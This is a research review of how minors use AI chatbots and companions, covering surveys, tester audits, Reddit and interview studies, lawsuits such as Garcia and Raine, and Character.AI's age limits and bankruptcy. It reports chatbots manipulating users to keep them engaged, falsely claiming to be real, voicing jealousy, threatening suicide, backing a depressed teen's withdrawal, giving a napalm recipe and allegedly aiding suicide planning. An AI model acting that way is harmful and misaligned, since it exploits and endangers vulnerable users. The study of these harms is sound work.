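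Most minors use chatbots for practical things. In the Pew survey, 57% of teenagers had used one to look for information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun. *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England* describes the same pattern: schoolwork was by far the most common use, and there was little social use.

The best-known figure for companion use, 72% of US teenagers, is much higher than any in the table. It comes from a survey of 1,060 teenagers that Common Sense Media announced in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* gives that figure and reports that 52% used companions at least a few times a month and 13% used them daily. The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters" that teenagers could talk to whenever they wanted, which could include ChatGPT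 and Claude, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Slides by Robb, one of the survey's authors, show that the researchers excluded homework helpers but counted chatting about one's day, so a teenager who had once told ChatGPT about a bad day at school counted as having used a companion.

This definition is reasonable for finding out what teenagers do, but it doesn't show how many have a continuing relationship with a character. In the Australian survey, which covered both, only 8% of children had used a companion product, but 54% of those who had used any chatbot had done so for personal or social reasons, such as getting advice about a situation or talking through their feelings.

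Estimates of chatbot use for mental health vary just as widely. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* that almost a fifth of people aged 12 to 21 in the United States had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, up by almost half in a year, and that most of them had told nobody. In England, Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) found in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* that only 2.7% of 24,132 students had used general-purpose AI for mental health support in the past year. The American sample includes young adults, and more people will say they have asked for "advice" than for "support". It isn't clear that these differences explain a roughly sevenfold gap.

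Ofcom's recordings suggest that most children spend little time with chatbots. Those who used ChatGPT spent an average of 63 minutes a month on it, while those who used YouTube spent 52 minutes a day. The heaviest quarter of ChatGPT users averaged almost four hours a month, and the lightest quarter less than a minute. Companion apps had far fewer users, but they spent longer on the apps, about three hours a month on Character.AI and just over two on PolyBuzz. In a separate panel of 15- to 17-year-olds, only 1% visited PolyBuzz, but they averaged more than seven hours a month on it.

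The averages for companion apps are fragile because they come from only about 14 children (2% of 701). One 13-year-old girl spent 11 hours and 46 minutes on PolyBuzz over the month, which would be roughly a third or more of all the time Ofcom recorded on the app. She opened it 32 times on a single Monday. The software also missed chatbots built into other apps, such as Snapchat's My AI, and most children had only one device measured.

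### What minors type

*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt et al., 2026) examined what 3,363 American minors typed into AI apps between January and September 2025. The text came from the keyboard of Aura, an app parents buy to monitor their children's phones. A language model sorted each child's text in each app one day at a time, and the researchers checked its sorting against human judgement.

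Children used the AI as a tool on 62% of these "app-days". Violence and sexual role-play each appeared on 15%, romantic role-play on 8%, friend-like chat on 6%, and requests for support with sadness or anxiety on 3%. An app-day could fall into several categories. The violence category includes even punches in a made-up fight, so a lot of it may be no worse than a superhero film.

Use was very uneven. The typical child used AI apps on four days in nine months and sent six messages per day of use, but one child sent 2,865 messages to a single app in a day. Compared with 16- and 17-year-olds, users under 12 used chatbots less as tools and more for violence and for sexual and romantic role-play.

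Maheux and colleagues think their figures may understate the problem, since these children have parents who pay to supervise them. The figures could also overstate it, because a parent who has found something alarming on a ten-year-old's phone has a good reason to buy a monitoring app. Young users in the sample would then look more extreme than other children their age. Some recorded ages are also wrong or belong to shared devices. For example, eight users were listed as one year old.

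### Why adolescents might respond differently

The developmental argument is partly biological. In their review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) explain that in adolescence, the brain systems behind strong emotion become highly responsive while the prefrontal networks that support self-control are still maturing. A 14-year-old should therefore find it harder than a 30-year-old to stop using a chatbot that replies instantly and usually with approval.

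Adolescents are working out who they are and care intensely about what their peers think. A chatbot will go along with almost any identity they try out. That could be freeing, but they don't get the reactions from other people that help them judge whether an idea about themselves is realistic.

First relationships raise a similar concern. Maheux and colleagues worry that a chatbot partner which never disagrees and needs nothing in return will teach teenagers that relationships involve no conflict and no care for the other person. Sexual curiosity is normal at this age, though, and they accept that practising social skills with a chatbot may help some teenagers.

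Researchers have found that some minors use chatbots for role-play, romance and emotional support, and that some describe strong attachments to them. But the claim that minors respond more strongly than adults to a given chatbot feature because their self-control is immature is based on research on other technologies. Testing it would require giving the same chatbot to both age groups, which none of the studies described here did.

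Most of the evidence on design features also comes from research on other technologies. Milton and colleagues cite a review of online technologies that found that unpredictable rewards, social approval and constant new material weaken users' control over their time. For Ofcom's *Exploring the relationship between persuasive design on online platforms* (2026), researchers interviewed 40 children aged 8 to 16 about which features kept them online. They chose children who already said they spent longer online than they had planned or realised, and the study covered online platforms generally, not chatbots.

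Some findings about social media probably apply to chatbots better than others. A chatbot's next reply is an unpredictable reward, much like the next video in a feed. But a private chat has no audience of classmates, so comparison with peers, one of the main suspected causes of harm in social media research, should matter less. Attachment could matter more, because a chatbot, unlike a video feed, answers the user.

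Age also makes individual cases easy to misinterpret. Nagata and colleagues report that mental disorders most often begin at about 14 and a half. Many teenagers will therefore start using chatbots heavily around the time their first symptoms appear, even if neither causes the other.

### Surveys taken at one point in time

Most studies of minors measure AI use and well-being once, in the same questionnaire. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 47% of weekly users, 44% of monthly users and 33% of those who used it less often or never. On average, daily users rated their happiness at 7.9 out of 10, and children who never used AI rated theirs at 8.5.

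About 29% of the lonelier children used AI daily, compared with about 20% of the others, as calculated from the loneliness figures and the size of each group. As with adults, the figures can't show whether AI makes children lonely or lonely children turn to AI, and Common Sense Media acknowledges this.

Two surveys provide direct evidence of self-selection. In the survey, 48% of AI users who found it hard to make friends had discussed their feelings or problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who found it easy. In a British survey by the charity Internet Matters, vulnerable children were nearly three times as likely as others to use companion chatbots for friendship, according to The Decoder's *Vulnerable kids are nearly three times more likely to use companion AI*. Companion users would therefore look worse off than other children even if the chatbots had no effect.

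Dependence is harder to measure than loneliness. Common Sense Media found that 20% of young AI users, and 42% of daily users, would find it hard to go without AI for a month. Only 4% of users said "very hard". People can find it hard to give up something because it is useful, so these answers may reflect usefulness as well as compulsion. A better warning sign is that 28% of those who used AI for homework every day had trouble starting or finishing it without AI, but children who struggled to concentrate were already more likely to use AI for schoolwork.

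More formal scales also have problems. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, used questions adapted from a scale for dependence on other people. The researchers had no record of how much participants used AI or whether it interfered with their lives. Such scales can also miss people who consider themselves dependent, as happened in Milton and colleagues' survey of young adults.

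Nagata and colleagues report that poor mental health is linked mainly to using AI for social or emotional needs. Using it for learning or information generally shows no such link, and is sometimes associated with better mental health. Much of this research covers university students and young adults. It also doesn't establish whether social or emotional use harms mental health or results from poor mental health, because distressed people are the most likely to seek comfort. But it suggests that measuring hours of chatbot use without recording its purpose will miss most of what matters.

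### Benefits that minors report

Minors also report benefits from chatbots, especially for schoolwork. In the Pew survey, 26% of all teenagers said chatbots had been extremely or very helpful for schoolwork, 25% said somewhat helpful, and 3% said of little or no help. In the UK, 73% of young people surveyed for *Safer Internet Day 2026* (2026) found AI helpful for revising. In the same survey, 41% thought AI could be a great source of emotional support, and 45% worried about people their age getting really close to it.

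Okechukwu and colleagues report that 56% of the English students who had used AI for mental health support and rated it found it helpful. Of the users, 92% had also received some other kind of support, so the chatbot usually added to other help rather than replacing it. Many still wanted more support than they had. Among the American children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% said a chatbot had told them where to get mental health support, as did 48% of the lonelier ones.

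These ratings come from users, and the trials in adults found that people can enjoy conversations that do them no good. Similarly, a student may find a finished essay very helpful but learn nothing from it. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that nearly two thirds of US teenagers who use AI for schoolwork use it in ways that hand the thinking over to the AI.

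### Following the same adolescents over time

A study that questions the same people more than once can test whether distress comes before dependence or after it. Write D for a person's distress and A for their dependence on AI, with t marking the survey round. In its simplest form, the analysis estimates two equations:

A(t+1) = a·A(t) + b·D(t)

D(t+1) = d·D(t) + c·A(t)

If b is positive, distressed adolescents later become more dependent than their earlier dependence would predict. If c is positive, dependent adolescents later become more distressed.

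Nagata and colleagues describe a large study of adolescents in China. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health. The desire to escape bad feelings and have social contact accounted for much of the link. This is the best evidence so far that self-selection produces part of the pattern in one-off surveys, and it doesn't fit a simple account in which chatbots make healthy teenagers ill.

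The result is weaker evidence that chatbots do no harm. The study could have missed a small effect, or one that came and went between survey rounds, such as a few weeks of lost sleep. It also measured dependence on AI in general, so the result is little evidence about any particular product or feature.

Longer studies of companion users will have trouble keeping participants. *Living with AI Companions* began with 1,182 Character.AI users, but only 439 answered the second survey about a year later. As in the adult trials, those who dropped out may differ from those who stayed.

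### Teenagers' own accounts on Reddit

The most detailed descriptions of overuse come from Reddit posts. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, a paper for the CHI 2026 conference, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) studied 318 posts made to the Character.AI forum between January 2023 and April 2025 by people who gave their age as 13 to 17.

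They compared the posts with six signs that researchers use to recognise behavioural addiction:

- The activity dominates a person's thoughts.
- The person uses it to change their mood.
- They need more of it over time.
- They feel bad without it.
- It causes conflict with other people or other parts of life.
- They go back to it after trying to stop.

The researchers found all six in the posts. Many teenagers had started using Character.AI for comfort or creative play, and some later described lost sleep, falling grades and strained relationships. Others had cut down, usually because they noticed the harm, became busier offline or disliked the platform's new restrictions.

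Annoying restrictions have helped people leave. A company that makes its product less pleasant may therefore protect some heavy users by accident, but the same change could upset those who relied on the product.

The study can't show how common any of this is. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy", so posts by contented users were unlikely to be included. The forum had more than 2.5 million members, but most users never post and most posters don't state their age, so the 318 posts can't be turned into a rate. The posts also can't establish that the app caused the falling grades, because a teenager who is already failing at school may escape into role-play and later blame it.

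Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, began with 895,600 posts in 260 forums and ended with 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts that a language model had attributed to teenagers from clues in the text. Nobody verified the ages. Posters described AI companions as a source of comfort, a way to explore their identity and a place to rehearse relationships. They also described dependence, less time with people, and role-play that turned romantic or sexual when they didn't want it to. Some felt guilt or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial.

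The filters were again weighted towards problems, especially posts that combined attachment with distress. Even so, many benefits appeared, often in the same relationships as the harms. Because the balance between benefits and harms depends on the filters, it can't be used as an estimate for teenagers in general.

### Adults playing teenagers

Testers who pose as teenagers can check what a chatbot writes without exposing a child to it. Nagata and colleagues cite a study in which a fictional depressed adolescent planned to withdraw from other people and talk only to AI companions. Of the companions and emotionally supportive chatbots tested, 90% supported the plan.

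Common Sense Media (2025) reviewed Character.AI, Nomi and Replika and found that they easily produced sexual material, offensive stereotypes and dangerous advice. One companion gave a recipe for napalm. The organisation concluded that nobody under 18 should use AI companions.

A test like this is strong evidence about a product's safeguards. If a chatbot tells a supposed 14-year-old to avoid their friends, its maker has a problem to fix, even if this rarely happens. But, as in other audits, the result depends on the testers' messages, and real teenagers may never write anything similar or may ignore the reply. A figure such as 90% is also a share of the chatbots tested, not of conversations, so it doesn't measure how often a popular app would give the same answer.

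These tests would be more informative if researchers sent the same messages from accounts registered to a teenager and to an adult. Comparing the replies would show whether the product adjusts to age. Repeating the farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues in this way would at least show whether apps use guilt and curiosity to keep younger users talking. Results also go out of date quickly. Character.AI, for example, ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025.

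### The missing experiments

No known randomised trial has assigned minors to different chatbot designs, or to different amounts of chatbot use, and measured the effect on their well-being. Nagata and colleagues describe the evidence on adolescents as mostly cross-sectional. The closest research in their review found that adolescents took more risks when a computer character encouraged them to and fewer when it discouraged them. This research concerns advice rather than features that prolong use.

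Researchers have good ethical reasons not to assign a 13-year-old a companion chatbot designed to encourage attachment. An experiment that removes an engagement feature is much easier to justify. A company could randomly choose some teenage users to receive a plain goodbye instead of a message meant to keep them chatting, or no notifications after ten at night, and compare their sleep and mood with those of other users.

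Character.AI's change in November 2025 offers another route, a natural experiment, in which a rule or event separates people in a way that resembles random assignment. Researchers could compare users just below the age limit with users just above it:

effect = (change among 17-year-olds) − (change among 19-year-olds)

If 17-year-old users slept 20 minutes longer after losing open-ended chat, and 19-year-olds slept five minutes longer over the same period, the estimated effect would be 15 minutes. Subtracting the older group's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as school holidays. The estimate would probably still be too low, because some 17-year-olds claim to be adults and others would move to a different app. It would also measure the effect of losing open-ended chat as a whole, not any one feature. No published study of this kind is known.

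### What the social media debate teaches about small correlations

Researchers have argued for years over similar data on social media and smartphones, which usually show a small correlation between time spent and poor mental health. *Associations of smartphone use duration and loneliness with depressive symptoms*, a study of Korean adolescents, summarises the long-term research as showing that compulsive use is a better predictor than time alone, which predicts little.

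Sceptics argue that a small correlation means a small problem. A correlation of r accounts for a share r² of the differences between people, so r = 0.1 accounts for only 1%. The rest comes from everything else in a child's life and from measurement error. Part of that 1% may also arise because unhappy children use screens more. The stronger results for compulsive use don't fully answer this objection, because scales for compulsive use often include questions about distress, so some overlap with poor mental health is automatic.

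One good reply from people who are more worried is that 1% of the variance sounds smaller than it is. If half of all children are heavy users and half have below-average well-being, a correlation of r = 0.1 means that 55% of heavy users are in the unhappier half, compared with 45% of light users. If heavy use caused the whole difference, it would put an extra 100,000 of every million heavy users in that half.

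Another reply is that poor measurement hides real effects. With random errors, the observed correlation is

r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect accuracy. If children report their usage with a reliability of 0.4 and their well-being with 0.8, a true correlation of 0.18 would appear as 0.10. But errors aren't always random. If unhappy teenagers overestimate their screen time, the observed correlation will be too high. Recordings such as Ofcom's avoid this argument, though Ofcom's study didn't measure well-being.

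Comparisons between individuals can also miss effects on a whole group. If all but one child in a class spend the evening online, that child may be just as lonely as the rest. The correlation between use and loneliness would then be close to zero even if the technology had made the whole class lonelier. The same could happen with chatbots, but it is unlikely at present because few children use companions enough.

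The debate is partly about what to do while the evidence is unclear. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, concludes from the history of social media that voluntary promises by companies did little, that waiting for scientific proof left people unprotected, and that a lack of company data delayed action. It also acknowledges the risk that lawmakers will adopt untested rules. For example, a rule could harm a lonely teenager by cutting off access to a chatbot that is their only confidant, and surveys of the remaining users would not detect that harm.

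Small correlations are poor grounds for either alarm or reassurance. In Common Sense Media's survey, the difference in happiness between daily users and children who never use AI was 0.6 points out of 10, and more than 80% of daily users still rated their happiness at 7 or above. These results make a severe effect on the typical child unlikely, but they are fully compatible with a severe effect on a few children, which is what the Reddit posts describe.

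### Engagement features apart from harmful content

Much of the alarming evidence on minors concerns what chatbots write rather than how they hold attention. In a survey of 3,466 US adolescents described by Nagata and colleagues, 47.1% reported at least one harm from a chatbot, and 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 17% of young chatbot users had seen something they felt wasn't OK or meant for their age, and most of that group hadn't told a trusted adult.

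Content filters address harmful answers, such as a disastrous reply about self-harm, which a chatbot can give even if it has no hooks, streaks or notifications. They do almost nothing to stop a chatbot from keeping a child awake with an innocent adventure story. Some replies combine harmful content with pressure to keep using the chatbot, such as encouragement to give up friends and talk only to AI.

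JCOTS names four design features as likely causes of emotional harm: sycophancy, human-like design, tactics that prolong conversations, and poor ways to end them. It finds little evidence so far that any of these causes harm across the population, and says that evidence on minors is limited. The experiments on adults partly support its view, since a curiosity hook delayed people who were leaving and a warmer manner increased attachment. It is not known whether either effect is stronger in minors.

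The keystroke study provides weak evidence of what engagement-based training might favour. Children typed the most words on days when their chatbot conversations involved violence, followed by days with sexual and then romantic role-play. Maheux and colleagues see a conflict between engagement and safety, because a company that rewards long conversations would be rewarding this content. But word counts are an imperfect measure of engagement, since writing a story takes more words than asking a maths question, however gripping either is. The study also recorded only what the children typed, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the child or the chatbot had started the violence.

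The case against engagement features for minors depends on three claims, some better supported than others. The first is that particular features lengthen conversations, which researchers have shown in adults over periods of minutes. The second is that long conversations displace sleep, schoolwork or time with friends, which some teenagers report from experience. The third is that this displacement harms their well-being. This is plausible, especially for lost sleep, but no study of minors and chatbots has separated the effects of displacement from those of the troubles that led them to chat so much.

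Companies could test the first two links with records they already have. If an A/B test included accounts they believe belong to minors, they could publish those accounts' results separately, including how many more conversations ran past midnight on school nights.

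## Users' accounts, lawsuits and company documents

Without such figures from companies, much of what outsiders know about severe cases comes from interviews, saved chats and court files. These sources can show the order of events, such as whether a user stopped seeing friends before or after a companion chatbot began prompting them to spend more time on it. Saved chats also preserve the chatbot's exact words, and internal documents can show what a company's staff knew and when.

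Individual cases can't show how common an experience is, because people with a striking story are more likely to volunteer for an interview, and families sue after a disaster. They also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT's replies may have helped some of them and harmed others, but neither individual cases nor OpenAI's estimate can establish the proportions.

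### Sixteen people in relationships with companions

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, published in September 2026, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared chat excerpts in response to prompts such as "a bedtime conversation". The researchers could therefore read some of the companions' actual words, but only those the participants chose to share. Six of the 16 had their relationship with a general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok.

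Chen and Hiniker sort the companions' behaviour into three groups, the first of which they call "manufacturing intimacy". Companions pushed the relationship forward, agreed with the user about nearly everything and claimed to be real. One assistant ended an essay by thanking its "human partner", and the romance began when the user asked what it meant. Another companion claimed to have eaten at a restaurant near the place a user was visiting. She knew it had made this up but still felt less lonely.

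The second group is "fostering co-dependency". When a student told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. Many companions ended each turn with a question. Some messages were mixed. For example, one companion agreed that a user should go out and talk to people, but added that she would always have the companion.

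The third group, "violating relational boundaries", includes jealousy, unwanted sexual messages and staged arguments. While one woman was visiting her boyfriend, her companion asked in phone notifications why she was with a person and not with it. Another woman's companion threatened suicide when she wanted to end the relationship. A user of the platform had based this character on a mentally ill figure from a novel, so the threat may have been in character, but the woman didn't know the book and the threat frightened her.

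Chen and Hiniker use these accounts to develop the idea of relationship-based deceptive patterns. These are interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. The term also covers older tricks such as confirmshaming. The idea explains how a chatbot can exploit good manners, since people reassure a worried partner, answer questions and try to make up after a quarrel.

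In the study's best example, a woman's AI companion would get angry and block her, and she would use up her free messages trying to win it back, then have to pay for more. In most of the other examples, the company's gain is harder to see. Chen and Hiniker write that companions are designed to hold on to users, but they had no access to the companies' training data or instructions, so they couldn't rule out that the companions were imitating romantic fiction.

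Applying the definition also requires judging what is in the user's own interests. One man's AI companion claimed to share his experience of being autistic in a family that didn't understand. The claim was false, but he felt it helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. An outsider can object to the deception without being sure that he was worse off.

Some of the 16 had already posted publicly about their relationships, so they may differ from more casual users of companions. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions let users end the relationship, match the user's level of intimacy instead of raising it, and stop ending every turn with a question.

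### Reliance and harm in donated chats

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the users' side of such conversations in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. They define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, which may be harmless. It becomes overreliance when it is increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy. They code relational harm (bad consequences that arise within or through the relationship) separately, to check how often it occurs together with overreliance.

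Five annotators looked for 14 behaviours related to overreliance in 114 conversations that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated. They found at least one of these behaviours in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible harm in only 12 (10.5%). Signs of heavy emotional reliance were therefore much more common than visible harm, which is a good reason not to treat every attached user as a victim.

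The 63.2% figure depends heavily on how long the conversations were. Overreliance-related behaviour appeared in 9.8% of users' messages. If it were scattered at random, the chance of finding at least one instance among n messages would be

1 − 0.902ⁿ

That is 64% for ten messages and 95% for 30. Real behaviour comes in clusters, so these numbers are rough, but they show that a high share of conversations doesn't imply a high share of dependent people.

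The 10.5% could easily be too low, because transcripts don't capture harm that never comes up in the chat. Among the donors whose files had usable dates, the typical chat history covered only a few hours, which is too short to reveal a lost friendship. Nguyen and colleagues also removed 41 transcripts that were entirely role-play, since a character's lines don't necessarily express the user's feelings. That is reasonable, but it could exclude real harm, since much of the conversation in the best-known lawsuit about a companion chatbot was role-play.

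### Allegations, findings and settlements

The four cases below are at very different stages. An allegation is one side's account of what happened. A finding is what a judge or jury decides after hearing evidence, and a settlement ends a case without a finding.

| Case | Main allegation | What a judge or jury decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies, filed in Florida in 2024 | Defective design contributed to a boy's death | In May 2025 a judge let most claims proceed, without deciding whether they were true | Settlement in January 2026 |
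| Raine v. OpenAI, filed in California in 2025 | ChatGPT fostered dependence and encouraged a boy's suicide | No finding by the end of 2025 | OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death |
| K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube, tried in Los Angeles in 2026 | Addictive features damaged a young woman's mental health | In March 2026 a jury found both companies negligent | $6 million in damages; both said they would appeal |
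| New Mexico v. Meta, tried in Santa Fe in 2026 | Meta misled the public about children's safety | In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken consumer law | $375 million in penalties; Meta said it would appeal |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, mostly one that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleges that he came to see the character as a romantic partner and withdrew from the rest of his life.

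In her design claims, she alleges that Character.AI made its characters seem human, let them have sexual conversations with a child, and lacked an effective age check and adequate warnings. According to her complaint, the character urged him to come home to it in their last exchange. The product could still be unsafe for a 14-year-old even if the model was only continuing a love story.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, so her order isn't a finding that Character.AI caused the death. She decided two points that matter for other chatbots:

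- **Product liability:** Garcia could treat the app as a product where her claims concerned defects in the app, such as the missing age check, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it.
- **Speech:** The companies argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's output. Conway was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She didn't rule that it could never be.

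It is easy to tell a design defect from expression when the feature is an age check, but much harder when it is affection, because training a chatbot to be affectionate is a design decision whose results are all words. A trial might have tested the distinction, but in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. Garcia's case therefore ended with no finding on causation, and Conway's order remains one trial judge's preliminary view.

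Families filed three of the related suits in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York (Law360, *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*). In January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state's Attorney General alleges in the complaint that Character.AI lacked parental controls and adequate filters, so children encountered violent and sexual material without their parents' knowledge.

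Much of the evidence in such cases never becomes public. A mother who testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) said Character.AI had insisted on arbitration, which takes place in private, and had then refused to take part when the family began it. She also said the company made her son give evidence while he was in a mental health institution, against his clinicians' advice. This is her account, not a court's finding. Private arbitration and settlements leave the public with one side's complaints and few records that could confirm or contradict them.

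### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August in a California state court. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that its replies discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They say its memory, human-like empathy and constant validation were design choices that deepened his dependence. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because its replies were too flattering can't have contributed, since it was released about two weeks after he died.

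In an amended complaint in October 2025, the family alleges that OpenAI once instructed its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, but from May 2024 told them not to change the subject or end the conversation. They allege that OpenAI did this to keep people using ChatGPT, and that Adam's use rose from dozens of chats a day in January 2025 to about 300 a day in April.

Continuing to talk to someone who mentions suicide can help them as well as increase engagement. Crisis counsellors do it too, and a chatbot that abruptly refuses may leave that person alone. It is therefore unclear from the instruction's wording whether OpenAI had a sound reason for the change but carried it out badly, or wanted longer conversations. Internal records of why staff made the change, and what they measured afterwards, would be much better evidence.

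In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death and argued that the full chat history shows Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used it. The company also said that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he broke the company's terms of use by getting round ChatGPT's safeguards. The family's lawyer objected that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT the way it was designed to work.

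Both sides could be describing the chat history accurately. Even a hundred referrals wouldn't excuse a reply that helped with a plan, though such a reply wouldn't prove that he would otherwise have lived. No court had decided between the two accounts by the end of 2025. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI in November 2025, with similar claims about GPT-4o.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

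In August 2025, Reuters reported on a leaked internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could write. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The rules allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child but prohibited it from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

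Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the examples were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. According to the document, acceptable replies were not necessarily ideal. The document is therefore good evidence of what Meta's staff had considered and permitted, but not of how often children received such messages.

Reuters found no rule against a chatbot telling users that it was a real person. It also reported the death of a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man, who fell while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was real and given him an address. His death shows that an on-screen disclaimer may not be enough for someone who believes such claims, though one case can't show how many people do.

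The document doesn't establish that Meta wrote these rules to increase engagement. The closest evidence comes from two people who told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. According to documents from New Mexico's lawsuit, made public in January 2026, child-safety staff had warned against romantic chatbots for minors. The state alleges that Zuckerberg rejected stronger limits, while Meta accuses the state of cherry-picking documents.

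### The social media verdicts

Two trials in 2026 tested related claims about social media. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. argued that features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications had hooked her as a child and damaged her mental health. The jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn users, and that this was a substantial factor in her harm. It awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

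The verdict shows that a jury can hold companies responsible for engagement features separately from the posts users see. But it concerned one person and doesn't bind other courts. "A substantial factor" is also a weaker claim than "the cause", so jurors could accept it even though she had other difficulties in her life.

The New Mexico case was less about addiction. The jury found that Meta had misled people about how safe its platforms were for children, and the state's evidence focused on sexual exploitation. Describing the $375 million penalty as a ruling on addictive design is therefore an overstatement.

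The Los Angeles approach may help people who sue chatbot companies over notifications or streaks, but it is less clear how it applies to what a chatbot writes. Jurors could set aside the videos K.G.M. watched because other people had made them, whereas a chatbot message asking the user to stay is both the design feature and the content.

### Character.AI's limits on under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company limited these users to two hours of chat a day until then, lowering the limit over the following weeks, and that it also introduced age checks. The decision followed pressure from lawmakers and a series of lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025).

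Minors could still use other parts of the app. The Kentucky Attorney General objects that the change was not a complete ban, and points to a new feature called Stories that minors could still use. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reports that the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, put the app's audience at the time at about 20 million monthly users, less than 10% of whom said they were under 18. The true share may well be higher, since children have a reason to claim to be adults.

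### Why the company went bankrupt

Character Technologies, the company behind the app, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, the US procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it cited high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators.

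The new chief executive, Colin Adams, set out the finances in a sworn declaration. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports that the app had about 12 million monthly users, who averaged about 120 minutes a day on it. In August 2026 it took in $5.3 million from subscriptions and a growing advertising business, and was losing $8–9 million a month.

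That income comes to about 44 cents per monthly user. Computing cost $56.1 million from January to August, according to Bot Mutiny, or about 58 cents per user each month. Even with two hours of daily use, the income didn't cover the cost of generating replies, let alone staff.

It is harder to establish whether the limits on minors contributed. When Character.AI announced them, *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* (2025) predicted that they could affect its income. Monthly users seem to have fallen from about 20 million to 12 million in a year. Even if every user who admitted to being under 18 had left, that would explain fewer than two million of the eight million lost. Some of the rest may have been minors who had claimed to be adults. Others may have disliked the age checks, the ads or the cheaper models the company had switched to. The two totals may also count users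 differently.

By contrast, monthly advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, and subscription revenue peaked at $2.8 million in the same month. Both might have grown faster if teenagers had still been chatting, so the limits may still have reduced income.

The limits on minors can't account for the company's whole loss on any plausible assumption. If minors had made up half of all users before the limits, far more than the company reported, and had each brought in as much money as an adult, having them back would add roughly $5.3 million a month in revenue. The company would still be losing about $3 million a month, even if replies to them cost nothing to generate.

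No known figure separates the cost of the limits from the effects of everything else that happened that year. According to Rijo, the lawsuits and regulators that pushed Character.AI to restrict minors also scared away investors, so the limits and the bankruptcy partly share a cause. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company considers its legal costs a contributing factor in the bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them, a view the computing bills support.

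### The sale

State attorneys general intervened two days after the filing. In a notice to the court, they alleged that the company had marketed Character.AI as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They also reserved their right to object to a sale. The notice is not a finding about what the company knew.

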